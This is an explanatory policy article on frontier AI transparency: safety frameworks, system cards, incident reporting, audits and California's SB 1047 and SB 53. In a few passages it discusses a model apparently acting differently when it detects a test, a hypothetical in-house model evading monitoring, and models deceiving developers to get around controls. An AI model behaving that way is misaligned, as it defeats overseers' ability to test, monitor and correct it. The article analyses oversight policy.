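# Transparency and accountability requirements for frontier AI developers: reporting, audits and public trust

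## What frontier AI developers report, and who can check it

Transparency and accountability requirements make frontier AI developers, the companies building the most capable AI models, publish how they manage severe risks, report serious incidents, and let outsiders check what they say. Some requirements are laws, and others are pledges that a company makes to the public or to a government and can usually revise. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first written policy of this kind in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on that policy by the research institute GovAI, 11 other companies have followed, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on the companies' documents for their own rules.

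The California bill analysed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) singles out the most serious risks: models that give expert help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human supervision, or escape the control of their developer or user.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability, but definitions of the frontier differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes every general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, so models drop out as newer ones overtake them. California instead defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Brundage and colleagues prefer to use capability because it is closer to what makes a model dangerous. But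 a company can know a model's training compute before training ends, and so before anyone has tested the model.

The developer of a frontier model knows far more about its risks than anyone outside the company. It has the training records, the full results of its own tests, and logs of what the model did inside the company. It also has the model earlier than the public does. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, dates its observations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, before the model's release on 9 November. The developer also has versions that most outsiders never see. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the same underlying model comes in two forms. Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A member of the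 public who tests Fable for dangerous biology capabilities therefore learns how well the safeguards hold, but little about what the model could do without them.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report faults in AI systems, points out that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, especially when people use a model in settings nobody planned for. Brundage and colleagues add that the people who judge whether a model is safe enough have a conflict of interest, because they work for a company that gains from releasing it.

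### The four instruments

A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. Companies and laws also call it a responsible scaling policy, a preparedness framework or a frontier AI framework. Its core is usually a set of capability thresholds, each with the protections required for models that pass it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has a threshold for models that can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. For such models Anthropic promises, among other things, automated filters against misuse, controls on who is exempt from the filters, and bounties for people who find ways around them.

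There are limits to how far readers can hold Anthropic to its policy. Alongside its own plans, the company publishes more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, but it declines to commit to following them on its own, arguing that pausing alone could hand the lead to less careful competitors. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy. Version 3.4 is the ninth since 2023, though the company logs the changes publicly. It keeps a separate framework for complying with California's law, and says this framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control.

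A transparency report covers a single model, while the framework covers a company's models in general. The developer publishes the report with a new model and describes the model's uses, the tests for severe risk and their results. Companies usually call this report a system card or model card. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through the card that Anthropic published in November 2026. The card's topics include biological threats, cyberattacks, influence campaigns and the model's safety when it acts as an agent.

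A long card can still leave out information readers need. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 inwardly treated a situation as a test, and let that shape a substantive choice, in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass the safety tests in the card and misbehave afterwards. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Outsiders cannot easily make that estimate without access to the model's internals.

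Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy, and a flaw as a weakness that may not have hurt anyone yet. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and found little agreement on what to ask. One OpenAI form has seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports.

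Channels like these let users and researchers report problems, while a reporting law requires the developer itself to report to the state in writing. On the California form, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection outlined it in September 2025, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. A weakness of this approach is that often only the developer can notice the event, and the developer also makes the first judgement about whether it qualifies.

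Whistleblower protection lets employees disclose a danger or a broken commitment without losing their jobs or suffering other retaliation. It produces no regular document, but it matters because employees can compare what a company publishes with what it does. Anthropic, for instance, promises to share unredacted versions of its periodic risk reports with at least 200 of its staff. Employees may report suspected breaches of the scaling policy anonymously and choose among recipients, one of whom must be a board member if the report concerns the executive in charge of the policy. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. A March 2026 update (Anthropic, 2026) expanded the reporting channels and let employees ask informally about possible violations. But the recipients named in the policy are executives and board members,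 so an employee who thinks the leadership itself has gone wrong needs someone outside the company to report to, such as a state attorney general, and legal protection for doing so.

### Who does the checking

Companies choose what to write in their frameworks, system cards and incident reports, so it matters who checks them. In a first-party check, the company examines itself. In a second-party check, a contractor chosen and paid by the company examines it. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, divides AI audits in roughly this way.

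The terms "second-party" and "third-party" are used inconsistently, so the label alone is weak evidence that an auditor is independent. For the standards body ANSI, a second-party auditor is a customer or business partner who examines a supplier. A customer wants to find faults, whereas a contractor hired by the developer may have a reason to overlook them to win the next contract. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) applies "third-party" to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system, which could include a consultant paid by the developer.

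NTIA notes that companies often keep internal evaluations private and that pressure to disclose them may discourage rigorous self-examination (presumably because people write less frankly when outsiders will read the result). But a company may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would.

Actual arrangements tend to fall between the categories. Anthropic paid nothing for METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.2, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But METR depended on Anthropic for access to an unreleased model, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary before METR approved the final version. METR states the payment and editing terms at the top of the summary, so readers can at least take them into account.

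Anthropic sets tighter conditions for outside reviews of its risk reports. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, the reviewers must have no close personal relationships there, and their revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. They may publish criticism but not confidential details. Anthropic still selects the reviewers, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must approve them. Anthropic commits to a full public review only when a report covers a model capable enough to automate or dramatically speed up AI research and also omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. In other cases, the trust can ask for a review, which may be private.

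### Testing a model and auditing a company

A third-party evaluation is a test of a model by people outside the company that built it. An audit is wider: an outside check of a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. (NTIA uses the word more loosely and would let a company audit itself.)

In the autumn of 2026, METR tested Anthropic's model Mythos 5.2 and separately assessed the company more broadly. It tested the model through the API, the interface that software developers use, and also had some information from Anthropic, including answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR concluded that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with verifiable answers. It based this mainly on a strong result on one task, a contest in training a small language model quickly, and on what Anthropic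 had told it. For a broader picture of how far AI has automated research inside Anthropic, METR refers readers to the company assessment, which drew on much more internal information.

Testing a model covers only part of what its developer does. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole organisation by one part of it. A model can do well on every test while its developer protects the weights badly (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) or runs something more dangerous in-house. They therefore propose that auditors also examine information security, internal deployment and how a company makes decisions about safety. In their judgement, auditing in this full sense did not yet exist as of December 2025. Most outside evaluators could only send a model queries and read its answers. The tests were done once, and companies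 frequently updated their systems without giving evaluators access to test them again.

An audit is also only as good as the standard it applies. If a company claims only to have thought about safety before a release, an auditor can confirm the claim, but the public learns little from it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to apply outside standards as well as the company's own promises. Anthropic commits to a third-party review about once a year of whether it has followed the main procedures in its scaling policy. The review does not assess substantive outcomes, so Anthropic could get a good result even if the level of risk were high.

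### Public and confidential reports

A developer can publish a report, give it to a regulator in confidence, or do both with different versions. Developers have decent reasons to withhold some details. A detailed account of how a model might help someone build a weapon could itself help that person, and a description of a company's defences is useful to a thief. Protecting trade secrets is a more self-interested reason, but a legitimate one. However, outsiders cannot tell whether the withheld details would have changed their minds.

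California uses both routes. Companies publish their frameworks and send confidential summaries of the risks from internal deployment to the state's emergency office. Anthropic does something similar voluntarily. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes sections on unreleased models and on the scope of its redactions. Under Anthropic's scaling policy, the public gets a redacted version of such a report, and ordinary staff get one with minimal redactions. An outside reviewer, if there is one, sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic commits to disclosing that each redaction in the public version exists and to aiming for a brief justification, which it concedes will often be very general.

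A regulator that receives the full, confidential version of a report can act on details that the public never sees, but only if it employs people who understand them. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can build and keep such expertise at the necessary scale.

### Risk and trust

Any of these rules can be judged by whether it reduces risk, for example because a company finds a fault sooner or holds a model back, and by whether it makes the public trust developers. These two outcomes may depend on different things. What an examiner can see and whether the company must act on the findings affect risk most directly, while trust depends heavily on who the examiner is. NTIA calls independence crucial to public confidence in the results. DSIT, the British technology ministry, says in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* that the organisation doing the checking matters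 as much to the public as the process does.

Suppose a developer discovers that a model it uses only in-house has been evading monitoring, and reports this to a regulator in confidence. The regulator presses for a fix, and the developer makes one. The reporting rule has reduced the risk, but the public has heard nothing and has no new reason to trust the developer. If the story leaks a year later, people may well trust both the developer and the regulator less.

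Financial auditors have long faced what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap": the public takes an audit as a guarantee that there is no fraud, but auditors promise much less. Similarly, a favourable audit of an AI company's procedures could win public trust without making its models any less dangerous.

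## The 2024 veto and California's expert report: the argument for compulsory disclosure

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, on 29 September 2024, partly because he worried that a safety rule might reassure people without protecting them. The bill combined disclosure and audits with limits on which models a company could release.

### What SB 1047 would have required

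The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a computing cost of over $100 million, and to some expensive modified versions of them. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

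Before training such a model, a developer would have needed protections against theft and misuse, the ability to shut down the model and every copy under its control, and a written safety framework specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer would have had to publish the framework, redacting only what was needed to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, and show the attorney general the full text on request. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it in-house for much beyond training and testing.

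This ban distinguishes SB 1047 from a disclosure law, because a developer could have published everything it knew about a model and still violated the bill by releasing it.

From 2026, the bill would also have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would see unredacted material and report on the company's compliance, its failures and its internal controls, and the company would publish a redacted copy of the report. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have to sign an annual statement of compliance, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. The bill would have protected employees and contractors who took concerns to the state. It would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have to approve the state's regulations on which models the law covered.

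The attorney general could sue developers that broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that only just met the $100 million threshold, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. A court could also award damages. A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider the quality of its safety framework, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers.

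### Newsom's objections

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by their size. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply the same strict rules to even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the setting was risky or the data sensitive.

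The first objection has some merit. The bill let a state agency revise the computing threshold from 2027, but the agency could not remove the $100 million floor, so a dangerous model that cost less would have stayed outside the law. The second objection is weaker for the harms the bill targeted, because a general chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen is dangerous even if that person uses it at home for free.

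Neither objection was to publication or audits themselves. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted." But he wanted the rules to be based on empirical evidence about AI systems and where their capabilities were heading. The bill's supporters thought this delay was risky. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" because catastrophic threats might emerge quickly.

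### What tobacco and oil companies kept to themselves

In the same month, Newsom asked three experts to advise the state: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared in June 2025. It takes no position on any particular bill, but it argues in detail for more disclosure.

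California's expert report bases its argument for compulsory disclosure on the information asymmetry between developers and everyone else. A company that profits from a product has a reason to keep what it knows about the product's risks private. The report supports this with two historical cases.

By the 1950s, outside studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. In public, the companies stressed uncertainty and supported organisations that called for more studies. "Doubt is our product," one executive explained. The companies also lobbied to keep the first warning on cigarette packets to a single line. Much of what they knew came out only through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement that cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

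The energy companies' case is similar. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures, melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming fairly accurately, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. In 1980 the Institute published a booklet that played down the risk, six months after a Stanford engineer had warned an industry task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

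Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI companies of the same motives. Some commenters on their draft still thought the comparison was unfair, because AI companies publish safety reports and invite outsiders to test their models.

A bigger problem with the analogy is that independent scientists were publishing much the same conclusions about smoking and warming while the companies denied them. Access to the companies' internal studies would have helped but might not have been enough. Bommasani and colleagues draw a similar lesson from tobacco, which is why they want independent verification as well as disclosure. But outsiders could study smokers and the atmosphere without the companies' permission, and they cannot do that with an unreleased AI model. In this respect, the case for compulsory disclosure is stronger for AI than it was for cigarettes.

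The report also presents pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belt requirements as policy successes. All three mainly control what companies may sell or build, so they are decent evidence that an industry can do well under safety rules but weak evidence that publishing information makes a product safer.

### "Trust but verify"

Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify", meaning that the state relies on developers' knowledge of their own models but has someone independent check their claims. They argue that even an honest developer can disclose only what it knows, and that developers do not fully understand this technology or its risks. Outsiders therefore have to produce new evidence as well as check what the companies already have.

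The report claims that third-party evaluation has three advantages over tests by the developer or its contractors. One is scale, because thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than any company employs to do it. Another is diversity, since people from other countries, professions and backgrounds notice problems that a developer's staff would miss. The last is independence from the developer's commercial interests.

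It is hard to get all of these from one arrangement. Scale and diversity come from letting anyone test a released model. But no company will show thousands of strangers its security arrangements or a model that it uses only in-house. The auditor in SB 1047 would have seen that kind of material, but it would have been a single firm in the developer's pay. The arguments from scale and diversity therefore mostly support legal protection for independent researchers, and the argument for audits has to rest on independence. (SB 53, the bill that followed SB 1047, contained an audit requirement only between July and September 2025.)

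Bommasani and colleagues want to protect researchers. Many developers' terms of service prohibit safety research, so a person who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour for such research. The report also recommends making clear how much time and access outside evaluators had, whether the developer paid them, and what they were free to disclose.

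### How disclosure could lower risk

A published report makes a model safer only if someone acts on it or changes their behaviour because they know others will read it.

Bommasani and colleagues' argument relies heavily on competition. If companies have to publish their safety practices and someone verifies them, customers, investors and journalists can see which companies are careless. They predict a "race to the top", in which careful companies benefit from the comparison. Without verification, a careless company could simply write a good report. But this also depends on customers caring about the risk in question. A business that buys a model to answer customers' emails will suffer if the model leaks data, but it would bear only a tiny share of the harm from a biological attack. Competition therefore probably improves reliability and privacy more than it reduces catastrophic risk.

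Disclosure also lets judges compare what a company promised with what it did, as SB 1047 would have encouraged. The report argues that careful companies could also benefit, because they could show that they had followed good practice. However, courts mostly act after harm has occurred, and a company that expects lawsuits has a reason to keep its promises vague.

Governments can use the information when they buy AI systems, decide whether further rules are necessary, and choose which companies to investigate. A confidential report can be enough for these purposes, though several people who commented on the draft doubted that California had the expertise to use one.

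Finally, a duty to report can change what a company does before anyone outside reads the report. An executive who has to sign a statement of compliance has a personal reason to find out whether the staff really ran the tests. There is modest evidence for this kind of effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) says that companies developed internal transparency processes after being asked for reports for the 2024 edition of the index, which scores developers on what they disclose. But a company can develop a process for writing reports without building its models more safely.

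Bommasani and colleagues concede that the effects of transparency are hard to measure because they are diffuse and indirect. They also discuss the fear of "transparency washing", some scholars' term for governments settling for disclosure and never achieving anything more substantial. They respond that disclosures should be public and that there should be a concrete plan for using them.

### What companies published voluntarily

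The case for compulsory disclosure depends partly on how reliably developers published safety reports when no law required them to, and their record in 2025 was poor.

Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently breaking promises made to the US government and at international summits. Google had called the release "experimental", although it soon offered the model to all its free users. A card followed on 16 April, about three weeks after the release. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, the card did not mention outside testing until an update on 28 April, which did not name the testers. A longer report seems to have appeared only in late June (Fortune, 2025).

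Google told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had reneged on its commitments. This was arguably true, because its pledge to report publicly on its models' capabilities set no deadline. But without a deadline, a company can report months after releasing a model, which is of little use to people who rely on the model in the meantime.

Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's. OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's own reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. That may have been a fair description, but it left the company to decide which of its models needed a report. A law can define which models need one, and set the deadline and minimum contents.

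The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators concern how the company built its flagship model, 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern what happens after release. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

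The average final score on the index was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and according to Stanford HAI they share no information about their models' risks or what they do to reduce them. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year, and OpenAI's fell by 14.

These falls probably overstate how much disclosure declined, because Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, and some of the others became stricter. Other evidence more clearly suggests that companies became less willing to disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) states that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

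The index is only a rough guide to catastrophic risk, since a company scores as many points for disclosing its water use as for disclosing its risk thresholds. It is also not independent of the California report. Rishi Bommasani was a lead author of both, and the report used the index's 2024 edition as its main evidence that developers were opaque.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all landed in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. If so, publishing comparisons has not been enough to start the predicted race to the top on openness among them. The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses, and business customers may ask for more information.

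### Whether there was enough evidence to regulate

Someone could accept all of this and still object that nobody had shown the catastrophic risks to be real. Bommasani and colleagues admit that the evidence was incomplete. Some experts thought the danger from AI-enabled biological attacks, large-scale hacking and loss of control was decades away, while others thought it could arrive within months.

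Bommasani and colleagues begin their reply with what the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an expert review with contributors from many countries, calls the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose useless rules, while one that waits for proof may act too late. The researchers add that models, simulations and tests can justify action, as well as observed harm. For example, nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

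The evidence had also grown since the veto. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic said it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, first published weeks late, that the model had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. This voluntary reporting was useful, but policymakers got the evidence only when the companies chose to publish it.

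Bommasani and colleagues argue that thin evidence is a reason to require disclosure, because disclosure produces the missing evidence. They expect the cost to be low, since companies already have much of the information for their own purposes. They accept that some details should stay confidential for security or commercial reasons. They also note that American courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. Test results might qualify, but a company's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe probably would not.

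This argument is weaker for rules that would cost more if the risks turned out to be small. Publishing existing test results is cheap. Annual audits cost more, and commenters on the draft pointed out that evaluators had no agreed standards and often struggled to get access. A ban on releasing a model could be very expensive if the judgement behind it was wrong. The report's reasoning is therefore a stronger argument for compulsory publication than for audits, and it offers little support for the release ban in SB 1047.

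## The audit requirement in California's SB 53, added in July 2025 and removed by September

For about six weeks in the summer of 2025, California's SB 53 included a requirement that the largest AI developers hire an outside auditor every year. The bill was written by Scott Wiener, the San Francisco state senator who had written SB 1047. For the first half of the year, it proposed only whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. After the governor's experts published their report in June, Wiener added requirements for developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report serious incidents.

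The 8 July version of SB 53 did not require audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed them in its analysis for a 16 July hearing, arguing that the public should not rely on developers to assess themselves, just as a teacher would not let students grade their own exams. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments, and the committee passed the bill 10–0.

### What the auditors would have checked

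The audit requirement would have started on 1 January 2030. In this version of the bill, it applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and had annual revenue above $100 million. At least once a year, an independent auditor would have reported whether the company had substantially complied with its own safety framework, and whether any part of the framework was too unclear to judge compliance.

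The check for clarity was a good idea. A company can be caught breaking a promise to run a particular biology test before every release, but if it promises only "appropriate testing", it can claim success whatever it does. Requiring auditors to list vague passages would have given companies some reason to write fewer of them.

Like the yearly review in Anthropic's own policy, the audit would have checked whether a developer followed its framework, not whether the framework was any good. The committee seems to have wanted more. It hoped for auditors who could evaluate "whether appropriate methodologies are being used to mitigate catastrophic risks", but its clause did not require them to. It also argued that early independent audits of energy companies could have changed the course of the climate crisis. That argument supports letting outsiders study the danger itself, since an auditor who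 only compared an oil company's conduct with its own promises might have found nothing wrong.

The developer would have had to give the auditor everything it produced to comply with the law, plus any other material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents and assessments of models used only in-house. The audit team would have needed at least one expert in corporate compliance and at least one in the safety of large general-purpose models. However, the clause did not define "independent", and the developer would have chosen the auditor and presumably paid for the audit.

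Few people would have seen the audit results. The developer would have kept the full report for five years, and the auditor would have sent the attorney general a high-level summary within 30 days of finishing. The attorney general could have shared the summary with the governor, the Legislature, state agencies or the federal government, but the public could not have obtained it under California's public records law. The public would have received only an annual report in which the attorney general combined anonymised information from all the audits. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required each company to publish a redacted copy of its audit.

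The audit requirement might have reduced risk, because the attorney general would have learned when developers broke their promises. But readers of the annual report could not have told which company had failed its audit, so they would have had little reason to trust one developer more than another.

The penalties would have been light. An auditor who broke the rules, for instance by knowingly leaving a material fact out of the summary, would have faced a fine of up to $10,000, probably much less than the fee for the audit. A developer that knowingly skipped its audit would have faced a fine of up to $100,000, or more if this created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The embarrassment of a lawsuit by the attorney general would have deterred companies this large more than the fine.

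The committee chose 2030 because it agreed with commenters on the experts' draft report that the auditing profession was not ready. But it argued that part of a government's job is to encourage useful markets that would not otherwise grow, and that a four-year "runway" would give auditors time to prepare.

### When the audits disappeared

The audit requirement was still in the bill on 20 August. In its analysis for a hearing that day, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations wrote that SB 53 "imposes reporting and auditing requirements".

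By 2 September, the bill no longer required audits. In July, the privacy committee had listed an audit requirement sixth among its main amendments. The committee's summary of the 2 September version repeats the first five, with a higher revenue threshold, but leaves out the audit requirement.

The committee's next summary, of the 5 September version, lists the removal of the audits first among 13 "recent amendments". The list evidently covers all changes since July, because it includes the increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which was already in the 2 September version. Legislators may therefore have removed the audits before 5 September.

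The audit requirement was most likely removed on Friday 29 August, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee decided which bills on its suspense file would advance. The committee uses this file to hold measures with significant costs until it can consider them together. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025), a transcript of the hearing, puts the number of bills at 261. SB 53 passed by 11 votes to 1. Legislators often cut parts of bills at this stage. The committee's *Preliminary Results* (2025) show, for example, that it approved another bill that day after removing felony liability for an impersonation offence.

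This date fits an account from the AI news site Transformer. Its article *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, corrected on 5 September, reported that the audits had been "nixed entirely last week" and that the bill had changed "last Friday".

Cost to the state probably does not explain the removal, even though it happened in the committee responsible for costs. Developers would have paid the auditors. California's justice department expected to need about $2 million a year for all its continuing work on the bill, and reading a few audit summaries would have been a small part of that.

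### What else changed between July and September

In its analysis for a second hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". It again listed the audits first, but did not link specific changes to specific opponents. The table compares the version the committee agreed in July with the version of 5 September.

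| Provision | July version | 5 September version |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million, including affiliates |
| Highest penalty for a developer | $10 million, for a repeated knowing violation that creates a serious risk | $1 million per violation |
| Theft of model weights, or tampering with them | Always a reportable incident | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
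| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or loss of property | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test | Always reportable | Reportable only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| A model reaching one of the company's own danger thresholds for the first time | Reportable | Not on the list |
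| Contractors who report dangers | Protected from retaliation | Not protected |
| Risk assessments of internal deployment | Published, with redactions | Summaries sent in confidence to the state's emergency office |
| What a company publishes about outside evaluators | Their access, their independence and any limits on what they could do or disclose | The extent of their involvement |
| Power to change which companies the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

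The narrower definition of an incident is arguably as important as the loss of the audits. Someone who steals a model's weights may not hurt anyone for months. Under the July version the state would have heard about the theft within 15 days of the company discovering it, and could have prepared. Under the September version, the company could wait until somebody had died or been injured. (If the theft also threatened an immediate catastrophe, the company might have had to tell the authorities under other laws.)

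The September version of the bill also left out a disclosure rule from the July version. Under that rule, a company that mentioned an outside test in its transparency report would have had to state how long the testers had the model and whether it had restricted what they could disclose. Without these details, readers can mistake a two-day test under a strict confidentiality agreement for a thorough investigation.

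Some changes made the bill stronger. The July text required companies to write, implement and publish a framework, and by 2 September the bill also explicitly required them to comply with it. Legislators made the framework more clearly binding at about the same time as they removed the annual audit of whether companies followed it. The September version also gave frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue some basic duties, such as publishing a short report on each new model.

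The new penalties were lower for the worst violations but potentially higher for minor ones. Under the July version, a company that unknowingly published a document late, without endangering anyone, would have risked a fine of at most $10,000, and could have avoided it the first time by publishing within 30 days of a warning. The September version had a single maximum of $1 million, scaled to the severity of the violation, and no such grace period.

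### Who objected, and to what

The clearest objection to audits on record came from the California Chamber of Commerce, which represents large and small businesses. Ronak Daylami, speaking for the Chamber, told legislators at the July hearing that it was "heavily concerned" about the audit provision, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Daylami set the cost aside and argued that "no one understands this technology better than our own developers", so a "cottage industry" of auditors would not make anyone safer.

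Daylami also disputed the committee's use of New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill that had passed that state's legislature. The committee had cited the bill's audits as evidence that audits were important, but Daylami replied that the version New York passed did not require them. The committee seems to have accepted this, because when it compared the two bills again in September, it no longer mentioned audits in New York.

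Robert Boykin of TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, wanted the law to focus on risky models instead of large companies. He warned that detailed disclosures could expose trade secrets or help attackers, but did not mention audits. Chamber of Progress, another technology trade association, supported CalCompute and opposed the rest of the bill.

Legislators also pressed Wiener to compromise. Jacqui Irwin, an Assembly member who had not voted for SB 1047, voted for SB 53 in July but urged him to settle his differences with the opponents and make sure the governor could support the bill. She complained that the committee had had about a week to digest the new material. Wiener acknowledged "a disagreement about audits" and said that, given the previous veto, he needed the governor's administration on board.

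Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, defended the bill mainly by arguing that companies would write their own safety rules and then have to follow them. She considered this a fair response to companies that claim to know their products best. She also praised the requirement that companies warn the authorities within 24 hours of discovering an imminent danger. She did not mention the audits in her closing remarks, although her committee had just proposed them.

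Nobody mentioned the audit requirement at the September hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Wiener described the new revenue threshold, the $1 million penalty and the confidential reports on internal models. Bauer-Kahan praised the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. Members who had read the committee's written analysis would have known that the audit requirement was gone. The committee passed the bill by 12 votes to 1.

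Anthropic, which was not on the list of supporters in July, supported the bill at this second hearing. It argued in its letter that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. It welcomed a bill based on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". The letter did not discuss audits, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic thought about them. Anthropic had earlier suggested a revenue threshold of $100 million in a proposal for transparency rules, so the September bill was looser on that point.

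Transformer reports that on 11 August OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. If the state had accepted this for all of SB 53, OpenAI could presumably have avoided the audits. By 5 September the bill let the state's emergency office recognise federal rules on incident reporting that were at least as strict as California's. This resembles part of Lehane's request, but others, including TechNet in July, had also called for national coordination.

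Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, presented the final version as a reasonable compromise. Its vice president, Adam Billen, told the September hearing that the last round of amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders, and would for the first time hold companies to promises they had already made. His colleague Nathan Calvin told Transformer that some of the remaining critics were "just never going to be happy".

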